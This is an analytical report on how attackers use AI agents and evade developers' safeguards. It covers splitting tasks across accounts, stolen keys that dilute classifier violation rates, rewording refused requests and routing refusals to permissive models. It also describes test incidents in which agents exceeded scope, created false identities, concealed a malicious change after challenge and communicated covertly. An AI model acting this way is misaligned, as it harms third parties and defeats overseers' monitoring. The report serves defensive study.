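Most of the alerts that Microsoft lists for this campaign detect behaviour, such as a program setting itself to start automatically, giving itself administrator rights or reading the passwords saved in a browser. One alert detects tampering with the Windows component that passes scripts to antivirus programs for inspection. ChocoShell disabled that component to avoid being scanned, but doing so could trigger the alert.

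Rewriting a tool can also help it evade behavioural detection. Microsoft found that ChocoShell avoided one of Microsoft's behavioural alerts, which looks for suspicious web requests from scripts, as well. An agent can respond to such an alert as it does to a signature, by finding another way to do the same thing, but it has fewer alternatives. A program can look different in countless ways, but there are only so many ways to read a browser's saved passwords. Once defenders learn to recognise one of them, they can detect every later version that relies on it.

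Network traces can last longer than files. The oldest server on Microsoft's list dates from February 2026, while the two published file fingerprints date from July. At the end of July, Microsoft still advised customers to search their records for connections to that server. Such a search might find an infection whichever version of the malware had caused it. Encryption hid the content of CornFlake's messages but not the address a machine was contacting.

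But attackers can replace servers too. Half of the ten domains and addresses on the list first appeared on or after 15 July. GTG-20006's agents also researched and registered domains and configured the servers behind them, and the group's control panel could send infected machines a new list of servers. A blocked address therefore hinders the attacker for longer than a blocked file does, but similar automation can deal with both. The form of the traffic is harder to change because the malware and the server must both use it. ChocoShell disguised its messages as requests for a tracking image, which ordinary websites often use, and analysts could search for this disguise once they had identified it.

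Rebuilding tools matters least when attackers steal accounts. In one of GTG-20006's main methods, the attacker starts a sign-in and persuades the victim to enter the resulting code on Microsoft's genuine login page, which approves the attacker's session. The group used this method in a campaign that took mail from at least eight organisations. Antivirus software has nothing to scan in such a theft. The traces are in the account records, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar place or a newly registered device. An organisation can prevent this kind of theft by blocking sign-in by code where nobody needs it.

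### Have the costs moved to defenders?

Anthropic concludes from GTG-20006 that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". Spies used to have to build a new set of tools each time defenders learned to recognise the old one. If agents can rebuild the tools faster than defenders can write new detections, the defenders have to keep working while the attacker is hardly affected. Anthropic qualifies this with "at least in theory", and elsewhere limits the problem to defenders who rely on "static detections alone", which recognise files by their appearance.

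A good test of the claim is how quickly spies could recover without such a loop. *To Be (A Robot) or Not to Be* (Shields, 2025) describes how another Russian group, COLDRIVER, responded after Google exposed its LOSTKEYS malware in May 2025. The group was using new malware five days later, and Google never saw LOSTKEYS again. Shields does not mention AI. The group may have had the replacement partly ready, so writing it may have taken longer than five days.

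The exposure still set COLDRIVER back. Its first replacement for the final spying program was so clumsy that the group soon dropped it for a better one, after Google had seen it only twice in two weeks. After that, the group kept changing the programs that delivered the malware but left the final one alone, apparently because it did not expect defenders to detect it. This saved the group rebuilding work, which would matter less if an agent did the rebuilding.

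A simple calculation shows how much an attacker could gain by rebuilding tools faster. Suppose defenders take time *D* to detect each new version, and the attacker then takes time *A* to replace it. The attacker has a working, undetected version for *D* / (*D* + *A*) of the time. The times below are invented, except the five days, which comes from COLDRIVER.

| Defenders detect a new version after | Share of time undetected if rebuilding takes five days | If rebuilding takes one hour |
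|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 86% | 99.9% |
| 5 days | 50% | 99% |
| 1 day | 17% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 0.8% | 50% |

The agent helps an attacker little against slow defenders, because the attacker was already undetected most of the time. It helps most against defenders who detect new files within hours or a day, because it removes most of the benefit of fast detection. This supports Anthropic's argument and suggests that agents weaken the best signature-based defences the most.

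But the calculation assumes that security software does not recognise a rebuilt tool at first. If a behavioural alert detects the new version as soon as it runs, *D* is close to zero and faster rebuilding achieves almost nothing. The calculation also treats detection as only a delay. In practice, a detection may lead defenders to the attacker's servers, other victims and the stolen accounts, and rebuilding the tool does not undo that.

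Some of the saving comes from ordinary software rather than AI. The control panel that Microsoft found had a form for building new copies of CornFlake, with options to scramble names and text inside the program. A form like this can produce altered copies with almost no effort. A language model is more useful when simple scrambling fails and someone has to work out what triggered the scanner.

Agents seem to make this kind of work possible for people who could not do it themselves. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic describes a British ransomware seller, GTG-5004, who apparently could not have built the product's evasive features without Claude. The seller asked $400 for the ransomware and $1,200 for a separate tool advertised as making Windows programs undetectable. These prices suggest that the seller's customers valued evasion more than the ransomware itself, though they are asking prices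 and not recorded sales. In another case, samples of a Russian-speaking developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude writing the code.

Anthropic's claim is convincing for detections that depend on recognising a file, but much less so for defence as a whole. Nobody has published the figures needed to settle it: how long GTG-20006's rebuilds took, what they cost and how long each version lasted. It is also unclear how many attackers rebuild their tools this way because, as Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Anthropic's September report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse.

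Defenders may face more pressure earlier, before there is any malware to detect. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". One system that Google described in November 2026, exploit_agent, examined new software updates to learn which weaknesses they fixed, then built attacks on computers that had not yet installed them. Matthews reports that it could attempt these attacks without a hacker directing each step. To protect a computer against such a system, defenders have to install an update before the system can build an attack from it.

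## How is an attack made to look like legitimate work?

Rewriting a tool can hide it from the target's security software, but not from the AI developer whose model rewrote it. An attacker who uses a commercial model has to get each request past the model, which may refuse it, and past the developer's classifiers and investigators. One way is a form of masquerading: making the work look like something an honest customer would ask for. Attackers have disguised the work's purpose, the customer's identity and the business the work served.

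### A break-in presented as a security test

GTG-1002, the espionage operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, disguised its purpose. It targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. MITRE is more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible, citing only a "likely China nexus".

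Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators said the work was defensive security testing. The story was plausible because companies hire specialists to break into their networks and report weaknesses, and these specialists use many of the same methods as criminals. GTG-1002 also relied overwhelmingly on freely available testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, so the software in the transcripts fitted the story too. Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos, quoted by TechRadar, said the main change for defenders was the speed of such an attack, which leaves them much less time to spot it.

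Anthropic's two accounts describe the operators' lie differently. In the full report, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms. In a shorter summary, they told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. A developer could check the first claim by asking the customer for proof, but the second only gives the model a role to play, so the developer has nothing to check. The operators may have used both.

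The group's framework also used Claude to break each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing whether a password worked, and gave these tasks to other instances of Claude. The framework tracked progress, combined the results and adjusted its next requests based on what the agents had found. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the instance that carried it out did not receive the wider plan.

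The operators spread these instances over many accounts. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, described this at a December 2025 hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said the group used different accounts for different parts of the attacks and for different targets, and sent its traffic through a network that hid its origin. A reviewer who read a single conversation, or even everything from a single account, would have seen only part of the operation.

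### Hours of agent work, minutes of review

Anthropic's report gives two examples of how Claude and the operators divided the work.

| Task | What Claude did | What the human did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours: scanned the target, found a flaw, wrote and tested an attack on it, used the attack once a human had approved it, and explored the internal network | 2–10 minutes: reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
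| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours: logged in with stolen credentials, mapped the database, copied account details, created a hidden account for later access, and sorted the data by intelligence value | 5–20 minutes: reviewed the findings and approved what to take |

In these examples, humans account for about 1% to 14% of the combined working time. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work in the whole operation, which leaves 10 to 20% of the effort to humans. The examples may leave out some human work, such as choosing targets and checking results.

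The time people spent on each hacking campaign is a poor measure of how much they controlled. Anthropic estimates that the operators made four to six critical decisions per campaign, including when to move from reconnaissance to an actual attack, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. They also kept to the Chinese working day, with lunch breaks and national holidays, which agents running entirely by themselves would have had no reason to do. This schedule helped Anthropic attribute the operation.

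Claude's overstated and invented findings made more work for the operators. Besides the credentials that did not work, some of its "critical discoveries" were public information, and Graham testified that it claimed to have succeeded when it had not. Anthropic says the operators therefore had to check every result carefully, which is hard to do in two to ten minutes. Either the examples leave out this checking, or the operators discovered many errors only later, for instance when a password failed. Anthropic treats the errors as hallucinations, and nothing it has published suggests Claude was trying to sabotage the attack.

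### What gave the operation away

The disguise worked for a while. Anthropic's report attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack", and Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the detection came within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Anthropic had several detection systems, including classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which are analyst-written patterns for recognising malicious material. One of these systems raised an alert, and a human investigation began immediately. Anthropic has not said which system raised the alert or what it had detected.

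The attack's pace may have helped investigators detect it. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could match. (Anthropic first published this as "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it a day later.) But speed only shows that software is sending the requests. A legitimate company running many coding agents can also send several requests per second, so an investigator still has to find out what the requests are for.

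After the alert, investigators took another ten days to piece together the whole operation. Anthropic banned accounts during that time as it identified them.

### Working under someone else's name

An attacker with a stolen API key can pass as a real customer instead of inventing an innocent purpose. Anthropic calls this "cover" and lists resale value and free computing as the other benefits of stolen keys.

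GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, ran the month-long campaign, mentioned earlier, against European political parties and media, and also attacked think tanks and software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist collected keys that companies had accidentally left in publicly available software and used a program that rotated requests among them, which mixed the attacker's traffic with that of the keys' owners. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 known targets. The stolen data included information on party donors and members, and about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, some of which listed people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined this with data from older breaches in a dark web search service, where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

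The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic groups under the label GTG-50014, took AI keys from organisations they had already broken into. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks, and in that time compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a non-profit. Anthropic's records therefore showed the organisation that had lost the key as the customer behind this activity. In all these cases the attackers took the keys from customers' systems and did not breach Anthropic's own.

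Mixing traffic can defeat a monitor even if its classifier works as intended. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, explain that developers often add up a classifier's results into a violation rate to identify harmful users. Suppose that an attacker sends 200 requests and the classifier flags 40 of them. It also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 ordinary requests. The violation rate then depends on whose key the attacker uses:

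| Where the attacker's 200 requests go | Flagged requests per key | All requests per key | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own key | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| One stolen key with 9,800 ordinary requests | about 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Ten stolen keys, each with 9,800 ordinary requests | about 14 | 9,820 | 0.14% |
| For comparison, a key no attacker uses | about 10 | 9,800 | 0.1% |

The numbers are invented. The classifier flags the same 40 malicious requests in each of the first three rows. With ten stolen keys, the violation rate is barely higher than an innocent customer's. A developer could still catch the attacker by examining individual flags, since some malicious requests may be obvious when read alone. But across thousands of customers, most flags would be false alarms.

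The key's rightful owner may be better placed than the developer to notice misuse. A company that uses Claude to answer customers' questions knows that it has no reason to scan a political party's website, whereas the developer has to work out what is normal for each company. But a company that left its key in public software may not be checking how the key is used.

### A fraud made of ordinary conversations

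In the third kind of disguise, the attacker's business looks ordinary from inside the model's conversations. GTG-15001, a China-based app studio, built a network of more than 20 dating apps and advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for these personas.

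Users in the United States swiped through profiles, about three in four of which were Claude personas. Matching and messaging used up a quota, which users had to buy coins to refill. The remaining profiles belonged to real people whom the studio paid to do what Claude could not, such as make live video calls and follow users on social media. These people made the app seem authentic. Other software faked likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

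Little of this appeared in the conversations Claude handled. The system prompt, the standing instructions an app gives a model, read like that of an ordinary role-play or companion app. It did tell the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. An app whose users knew they were talking to software could include the same instructions to keep a character believable, though they look damning in hindsight. The fraud depended on what the studio had told its users and how it charged them, and neither was visible in any exchange.

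The studio also split its work across models from different developers. A small model from another company suggested replies for the paid workers to send, and an image-editing model produced pictures for the profiles. The developers of those models had even less chance of recognising a dating fraud. Anthropic later shared its findings with them.

The studio also disguised its apps to get them past Apple and Google, which review apps before admitting them to their stores. Its documentation described a part of the interface that became active only during store review. The studio varied the names in the code of its different apps to defeat the similarity checks that stores use to link them.

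### When only the whole is harmful

In both GTG-1002 and the dating apps, the individual steps look innocent and the harm appears only when someone puts them together. A smaller, invented example shows why this is hard to police. In it, a fraudster wants to trick a building firm into paying a false invoice. On Monday, they ask an agent to list the firm's suppliers from its website. On Tuesday, in a new conversation, they ask for an invoice template, and on Wednesday for a polite email telling a customer about new bank details. An honest bookkeeper could make all three requests in an ordinary week. They are fraudulent here because of who is asking and what that person will do with the results.

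A stricter classifier doesn't solve this, because a rule that blocks the fraudster's email would also block the bookkeeper's. But weak evidence can add up across requests. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is a fraudster, and a fraudster is twice as likely as an honest customer to make each request of this kind. Each request then doubles the odds of fraud, provided the requests are independent pieces of evidence.

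| Requests linked to one customer | Probability that the customer is a fraudster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 14 | 62% |

If the fraudster sends the 14 requests from 14 unconnected accounts, the probability for each account stays at 0.02%. Real requests are rarely independent, so the evidence would usually build up more slowly than in the table. Still, the calculation suggests why a monitor could detect a long attack even when no individual task revealed it, and why GTG-1002 would benefit from using many accounts.

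Other cases support the idea that splitting works. GTG-30006, an Iranian developer of surveillance malware, used free accounts across 16 single-user organisations and divided projects into harmless-looking web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "performed less consistently" when the developer spread the work over smaller sessions, but gives no refusal rate for those sessions, so it is unclear how much the splitting helped. A group in Yemen developing guided missiles also divided its work so that no single session revealed the aim.

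Some harmful work already consists of ordinary office tasks, so it doesn't need to be split up to look legitimate. A Moscow procurement manager, GTG-27006, used Claude to buy goods that were probably destined for Russia's government and defence industry. Anthropic describes the requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches as "individually mundane". But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way to get around European trade controls. A monitor that reads only a sample of such work may miss the one document that reveals its purpose.

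Sumers and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to examine a user's interactions together in February 2025, seven months before the company detected GTG-1002. In their example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site, or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. To tell the two apart, a model summarises each interaction, and a second model call combines hundreds of those summaries into a report on how the person uses the system. Human reviewers then read the most worrying reports and check the interactions they cite. In a test of the summaries of individual interactions, reviewers judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful.

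Summarising doesn't remove the difficulty, because a summary can't include facts that never reached the model, such as the dating apps' advertising. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested monitors, including some that used this kind of summarising, and found that agents that operate computers were substantially harder to monitor than ordinary chatbots.

A summary's usefulness also depends on whose interactions it covers. Sumers and colleagues usually combine those of a single user. With GTG-1002, this would have produced many partial reports until someone linked the accounts. With a stolen key, the report would mix an attacker's work with that of an innocent company. This is almost the reverse of the invoice fraud, since some steps may be plainly harmful while the account as a whole looks innocent. In both cases, the monitor is examining an account when it should be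 examining an operation.

### What did the model know?

In GTG-1002, the operators deceived Claude as well as Anthropic. They lied about the purpose of the work, and the Claude instances that carried out single tasks lacked the context to discover the lie. By this account, Claude did not knowingly hide anything from Anthropic.

The deception may not have been complete. Graham's written testimony says only that the operators used the false testing story "in some instances". Claude also divided the attacks into tasks, so some instances must have had more information about the operation than others. The story also became less plausible as the operation went on. A security tester might create a hidden account to prove that it is possible, but has little reason to sort a company's data by its value to an intelligence service. Claude's reasoning might show whether any instance treated the story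 as suspect, but Anthropic has not published it.

An instance that went along with an attack it should have recognised would be hiding it only if it also withheld or disguised something that Anthropic could otherwise have found. Anthropic does not report that any instance did this. Claude documented every phase of the operation in structured files, which listed the services it had discovered, the credentials it had collected and the progress of the attack. The operators wanted these files so they could resume work after interruptions and hand it over to colleagues, but the files also left a detailed record of the attack in Claude's own output.

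The dating apps are better evidence that a model can notice harm and continue anyway. In a small number of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some where users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character. It was deceiving the users on the studio's instructions, while Anthropic could read its reasoning.

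## What do attackers do after a refusal or a ban?

Claude refused many requests in other operations, and Anthropic banned the accounts it found. A refusal comes at once, often with a reason, and leaves the account open, so the attacker can reword the request and try again within minutes. An attacker who is banned loses the account and may not know which request caused the ban.

### Asking again

GTG-14021 covers three linked surveillance operations by people connected to Chinese police and state security. In one, Claude complied over many sessions. In another, apparently the work of a police academy student, Anthropic saw Claude refuse to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese party-state's term for suppressing unrest. The student prompted it again and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", with measures such as stopping them from filing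 petitions, summoning them for coercive interviews and monitoring their communications. Anthropic has not published the second prompt, so it is unclear whether the student disguised the purpose or simply insisted.

The operator of GTG-04001, the Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, had Claude design a system for scoring a radio station's staff and recommending whom to fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator kept it but renamed it in neutral terms. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator settled for a version attributed to anonymous sources. That version was probably milder, but Anthropic does not say whether it still identified anyone.

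The Turkish company behind the election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia also negotiated. After Claude classified one document as material for political defamation, the operators proposed milder wording and kept building the same capability.

Rewording a refused request may make the second attempt look innocent, but the first request and Claude's objection stay in the developer's records. A monitor that reads these alongside the second request can detect that only the description has changed. But honest users also rephrase requests after a mistaken refusal, so a second attempt is weak evidence of bad intent unless the aim itself is harmful.

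### The intrusion into Mexican government systems

The most detailed public account of an attacker working around refusals comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up. It reported that one person or a small group broke into nine Mexican government bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit had found the attacker's conversations with Claude exposed online, so it did not depend on Anthropic for its evidence, and outsiders could read both the refusals and what the attacker did next.

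The attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, in which organisations pay people to find flaws in their systems. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs and command history. "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions," it replied, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The attacker stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook instead. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026) adds that the attacker had Claude save a long guide to penetration testing, which influenced later sessions.

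About 40 minutes after Claude first refused, the attacker could run commands on a live server at the federal tax authority. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes this as the time it took to get past Claude's guardrails. But according to SOCRadar, the attacker also spent part of that time refining the attack on the server, so getting past the refusal probably took less than 40 minutes.

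Even after that, Claude continued to question the operation's legitimacy, ask for proof of authorisation and refuse to make certain tools, according to Gambit's Eyal Sela, whom Live Science quotes. The attacker sent 1,088 prompts, and Claude executed 5,317 commands in response over 34 sessions. None of these accounts gives the number of refusals, so we can't calculate how often Claude resisted. Despite the refusals, the attacker stole, by Gambit's count, 195 million taxpayer records and about 220 million civil records.

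Some of the alleged victims dispute this. The state of Jalisco denied a breach, and SC Media reports that the tax authority and the national electoral institute dismissed the findings. Gambit also had a commercial reason to seek attention, since it published its research while announcing $61 million in funding. But a second company, Dragos, supports part of the case. Its report *AI in the Breach* analyzes more than 350 files from the intrusion, mostly malicious scripts written by AI, and concludes that the attacker seriously compromised the office network of Monterrey's water utility. The denials therefore cast more doubt on the scale of the theft than on whether the campaign happened.

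The attacker also used OpenAI's models. Claims Journal reports that the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or needed more information, for instance about how to move through a network or how likely detection was. OpenAI said in February that its tools had refused the prohibited requests it identified. But according to Gambit's April technical report, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed data from 305 of the tax authority's servers and wrote 2,597 reports on them.

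Both accounts could be true if OpenAI was referring only to openly malicious requests, since a request to summarise a server's settings can look like ordinary administration. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) explains that the attacker used GPT-4.1's output to assign tasks to new Claude sessions. The attacker therefore seems more likely to have divided the work between the models than to have abandoned one that kept refusing.

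Anthropic and OpenAI both banned the attacker's accounts. Anthropic did so after investigating Gambit's claims, which suggests that its own monitoring had not stopped the campaign in time.

### Moving to a more permissive model

Some operators choose a second model because the first one refuses. One of the biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Some of the research could have made a virus more dangerous. The platform's developer built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse, so the scientists no longer had to respond to refusals. The developer also added a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer presented it as a remedy for excessive refusals.

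Attackers who switch models may accept a worse one. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable model on general release, to train its own models. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu gave up on it, and its employees moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. In another biology case, a researcher working on a dangerous virus used only Claude's weakest models, since the classifiers on stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judges that the researcher got mainly clerical help.

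Safeguards on one model therefore hinder an attacker most when the alternatives are much less capable. If a competitor offers similar abilities with weaker safeguards, an attacker who is refused may only need to change a setting to switch models. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 found NextChat, a tool that lets a user consult several models through one interface and compare their answers, on a server used in attacks on Mexican and Ecuadorian organisations in 2026. The tool makes switching easy, but Unit 42 does not connect it to any particular refusal, and the attackers may simply have wanted better answers.

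### Replacing banned accounts

The biggest switch after a ban came in a campaign to copy Claude's abilities, which Anthropic labels GTG-16005 and attributes to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The operators used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the results to help train Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

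That comes to roughly 850 exchanges per account per day. Losing one account would have cut the operators' traffic by about 0.03%. Anthropic banned a whole pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. The speed suggests that they had already prepared the second pool in case of a ban. Anthropic does not say how much traffic the operators lost in the move or how long the second pool lasted.

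The biology platform recovered more slowly. After Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026, the operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its users could still reach Claude through partner services that did not retain their data, so investigators had less to examine.

A consultant in Bamako, Mali, labelled GTG-50027, used Claude to build Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile networks and to produce a dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, the part that writes these dossiers did not require a court order. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the design, but the finished platform ran on local equipment with local language models, so it could keep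 running without access to Claude.

The consultant may not have chosen local models to escape a ban, since an intelligence service has other reasons to keep its data in-house, but those models would keep working after one. The group developing guided missiles in Yemen had likewise built an offline simulation toolkit that did not need Claude and remained usable after the accounts were gone. When an operator uses an agent to build something, the agent's developer has to detect the work before the product is finished.

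### More than a dozen failed routes

Persistence did not always work. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies, wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal planted malicious instructions in an AI supplier's automated testing system, which exposed its credentials, including keys to several developers' models. The criminal used these keys in further attacks, then tried the same method on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

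GTG-50020 was good at finding new ways to attack suppliers, but these successes did not lead to the unreleased model. Anthropic reports that the criminal tried more than a dozen routes and that every one failed, but it does not explain why. They may all have failed because a key stolen from a supplier opens only the models that the supplier is allowed to use.

The Mexican attacker also failed at one target. Inside the Monterrey water utility's office network, Claude found a gateway to the systems that monitor and control the water supply, and tried to guess its password with an automated attack. The attack failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems. SOCRadar attributes the utility's resistance to ordinary precautions such as better patching and more careful handling of passwords.

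### How much do retries help?

If a monitor catches each attempt with probability *c*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − *c*ⁿ. For example, if the monitor catches 80% of attempts, someone who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one through.

| Share of attempts caught | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 12 attempts | 50 attempts |
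|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 67% | 93% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 46% | 92% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 11% | 39% |

By this calculation, if each route had a 20% chance of working, GTG-50020 would have had at least a 93% chance of success. Its twelve failures in a row could have been bad luck, but it is more likely that each route had a much lower chance or that one obstacle blocked them all.

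A ban can expose infrastructure that other accounts share, which is one reason real attempts are not independent. Anthropic found the same commercial VPN exit point in two of the GTG-14021 operations. In one biology case, it traced a reseller's logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. Some accounts in the Alibaba-linked campaign carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigation of one customer could lead to others.

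If an attacker's first attempt has a 20% chance of success and each detection halves the chance on the next, the chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is only 34%, and further attempts never raise it above about 35%. An attacker can avoid this decline by replacing everything that links the accounts, but that takes more resources than opening a new account.

Refusals can help an attacker by showing them what to change. If the chance of success rises by ten percentage points after each refusal, from 20% on the first attempt to 60% on the fifth, the attacker has a 93% chance of getting through at least once. One AI lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

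The formula also assumes that one success is enough. That was true for the student who wanted a list of citizens to control, but a long intrusion may have to go unnoticed at every stage. If it has five stages, each with the same 80% risk of detection, and the attacker can't retry, it will succeed only 0.03% of the time. A monitor that is a poor defence against a single harmful answer can therefore be a good one against a long operation, if someone acts on the alert.

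### Who adapted?

After a refusal or a ban, the human operator, rather than the agent, nearly always found the way around it. Operators reworded requests, supplied playbooks, chose more permissive models and obtained new accounts. This is partly because a refusal comes from Claude itself, so someone else has to get around it, and a developer's ban stops the agent running on that account, so the operator has to restore access.

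Some of the changes were automated. The biology platform redirected requests without its users' involvement, and GTG-50020 switched automatically to stolen keys. But people had decided beforehand what the software should do. Claude helped write the biology platform's fallback, which is the closest any of these cases comes to a model helping to evade its own refusals, but the developer had misdescribed the fallback's purpose to Claude.

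Claude adapted much more independently to technical failures. During the attack on the Mexican tax authority, it edited a script eight times in seven minutes until the attack worked, according to SOCRadar. Dragos found that Claude recognised by itself that the water utility's control systems were important, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in them. Claude was choosing targets and methods within a break-in that the attacker had ordered. None of the published reports describes Claude deciding by itself to open a new account or to reword a request so that another model would accept it.

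## What did agents do in the 2026 test incidents, when no one told them to hide?

In July 2026, an AI agent opened new accounts by itself, under false identities, during a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new AI models. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic also found that agents in their own hacking tests had broken into real organisations. No attacker was involved in any of these incidents, and the testers had asked the agents to hack only practice targets. Whether the agents were misaligned or had made a mistake depends largely on whether they had good reason to know that the people and companies they attacked were real.

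### False identities on GitHub

AISI tested seven models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent has to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' classifiers against cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

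That is nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But these runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One Mythos 5 agent also took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort.

This agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the intended target may later install. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, explain that it had found a public project with a name similar to its simulated target's and inferred that compromising the project might help. The project was on GitHub, where programmers publish code and review each other's changes. The agent researched its maintainers, submitted a malicious change and created several false identities to press a maintainer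 to approve it. It also sent real people files and messages designed to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

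The edit is a clear case of adaptation after detection. The agent read the challenge, decided to respond and made the edit with no person involved, whereas in the misuse cases a human operator had at least wanted the operation to stay hidden. But the agent was hiding from the maintainer and other GitHub users. None of the four behaviours AISI describes as most significant involved hiding anything from AISI, which could read the entire transcript.

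The agent's attempt to get around GitHub's restrictions exposed it to AISI. It had sent traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through it on the morning of 28 July. Staff found the malicious change and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitor that followed the agents' actions as they happened, so without the Tor traffic, the discovery might have taken longer.

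AISI accepts part of the blame. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with models that had been through alignment training. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding the intended scope. But agents also went after outsiders in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

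### An audit that never existed

In OpenAI's tests, agents tried to fool the test itself. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark whose tasks each require an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a secret code called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work without access to the internet or to one another. Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

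Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

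In May, before the message board existed, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in an internal store of software packages. In early July, heavy agent traffic crashed the store, and OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the notes. Two days later, agents were communicating through the new copy in a different way, by writing messages in folder names.

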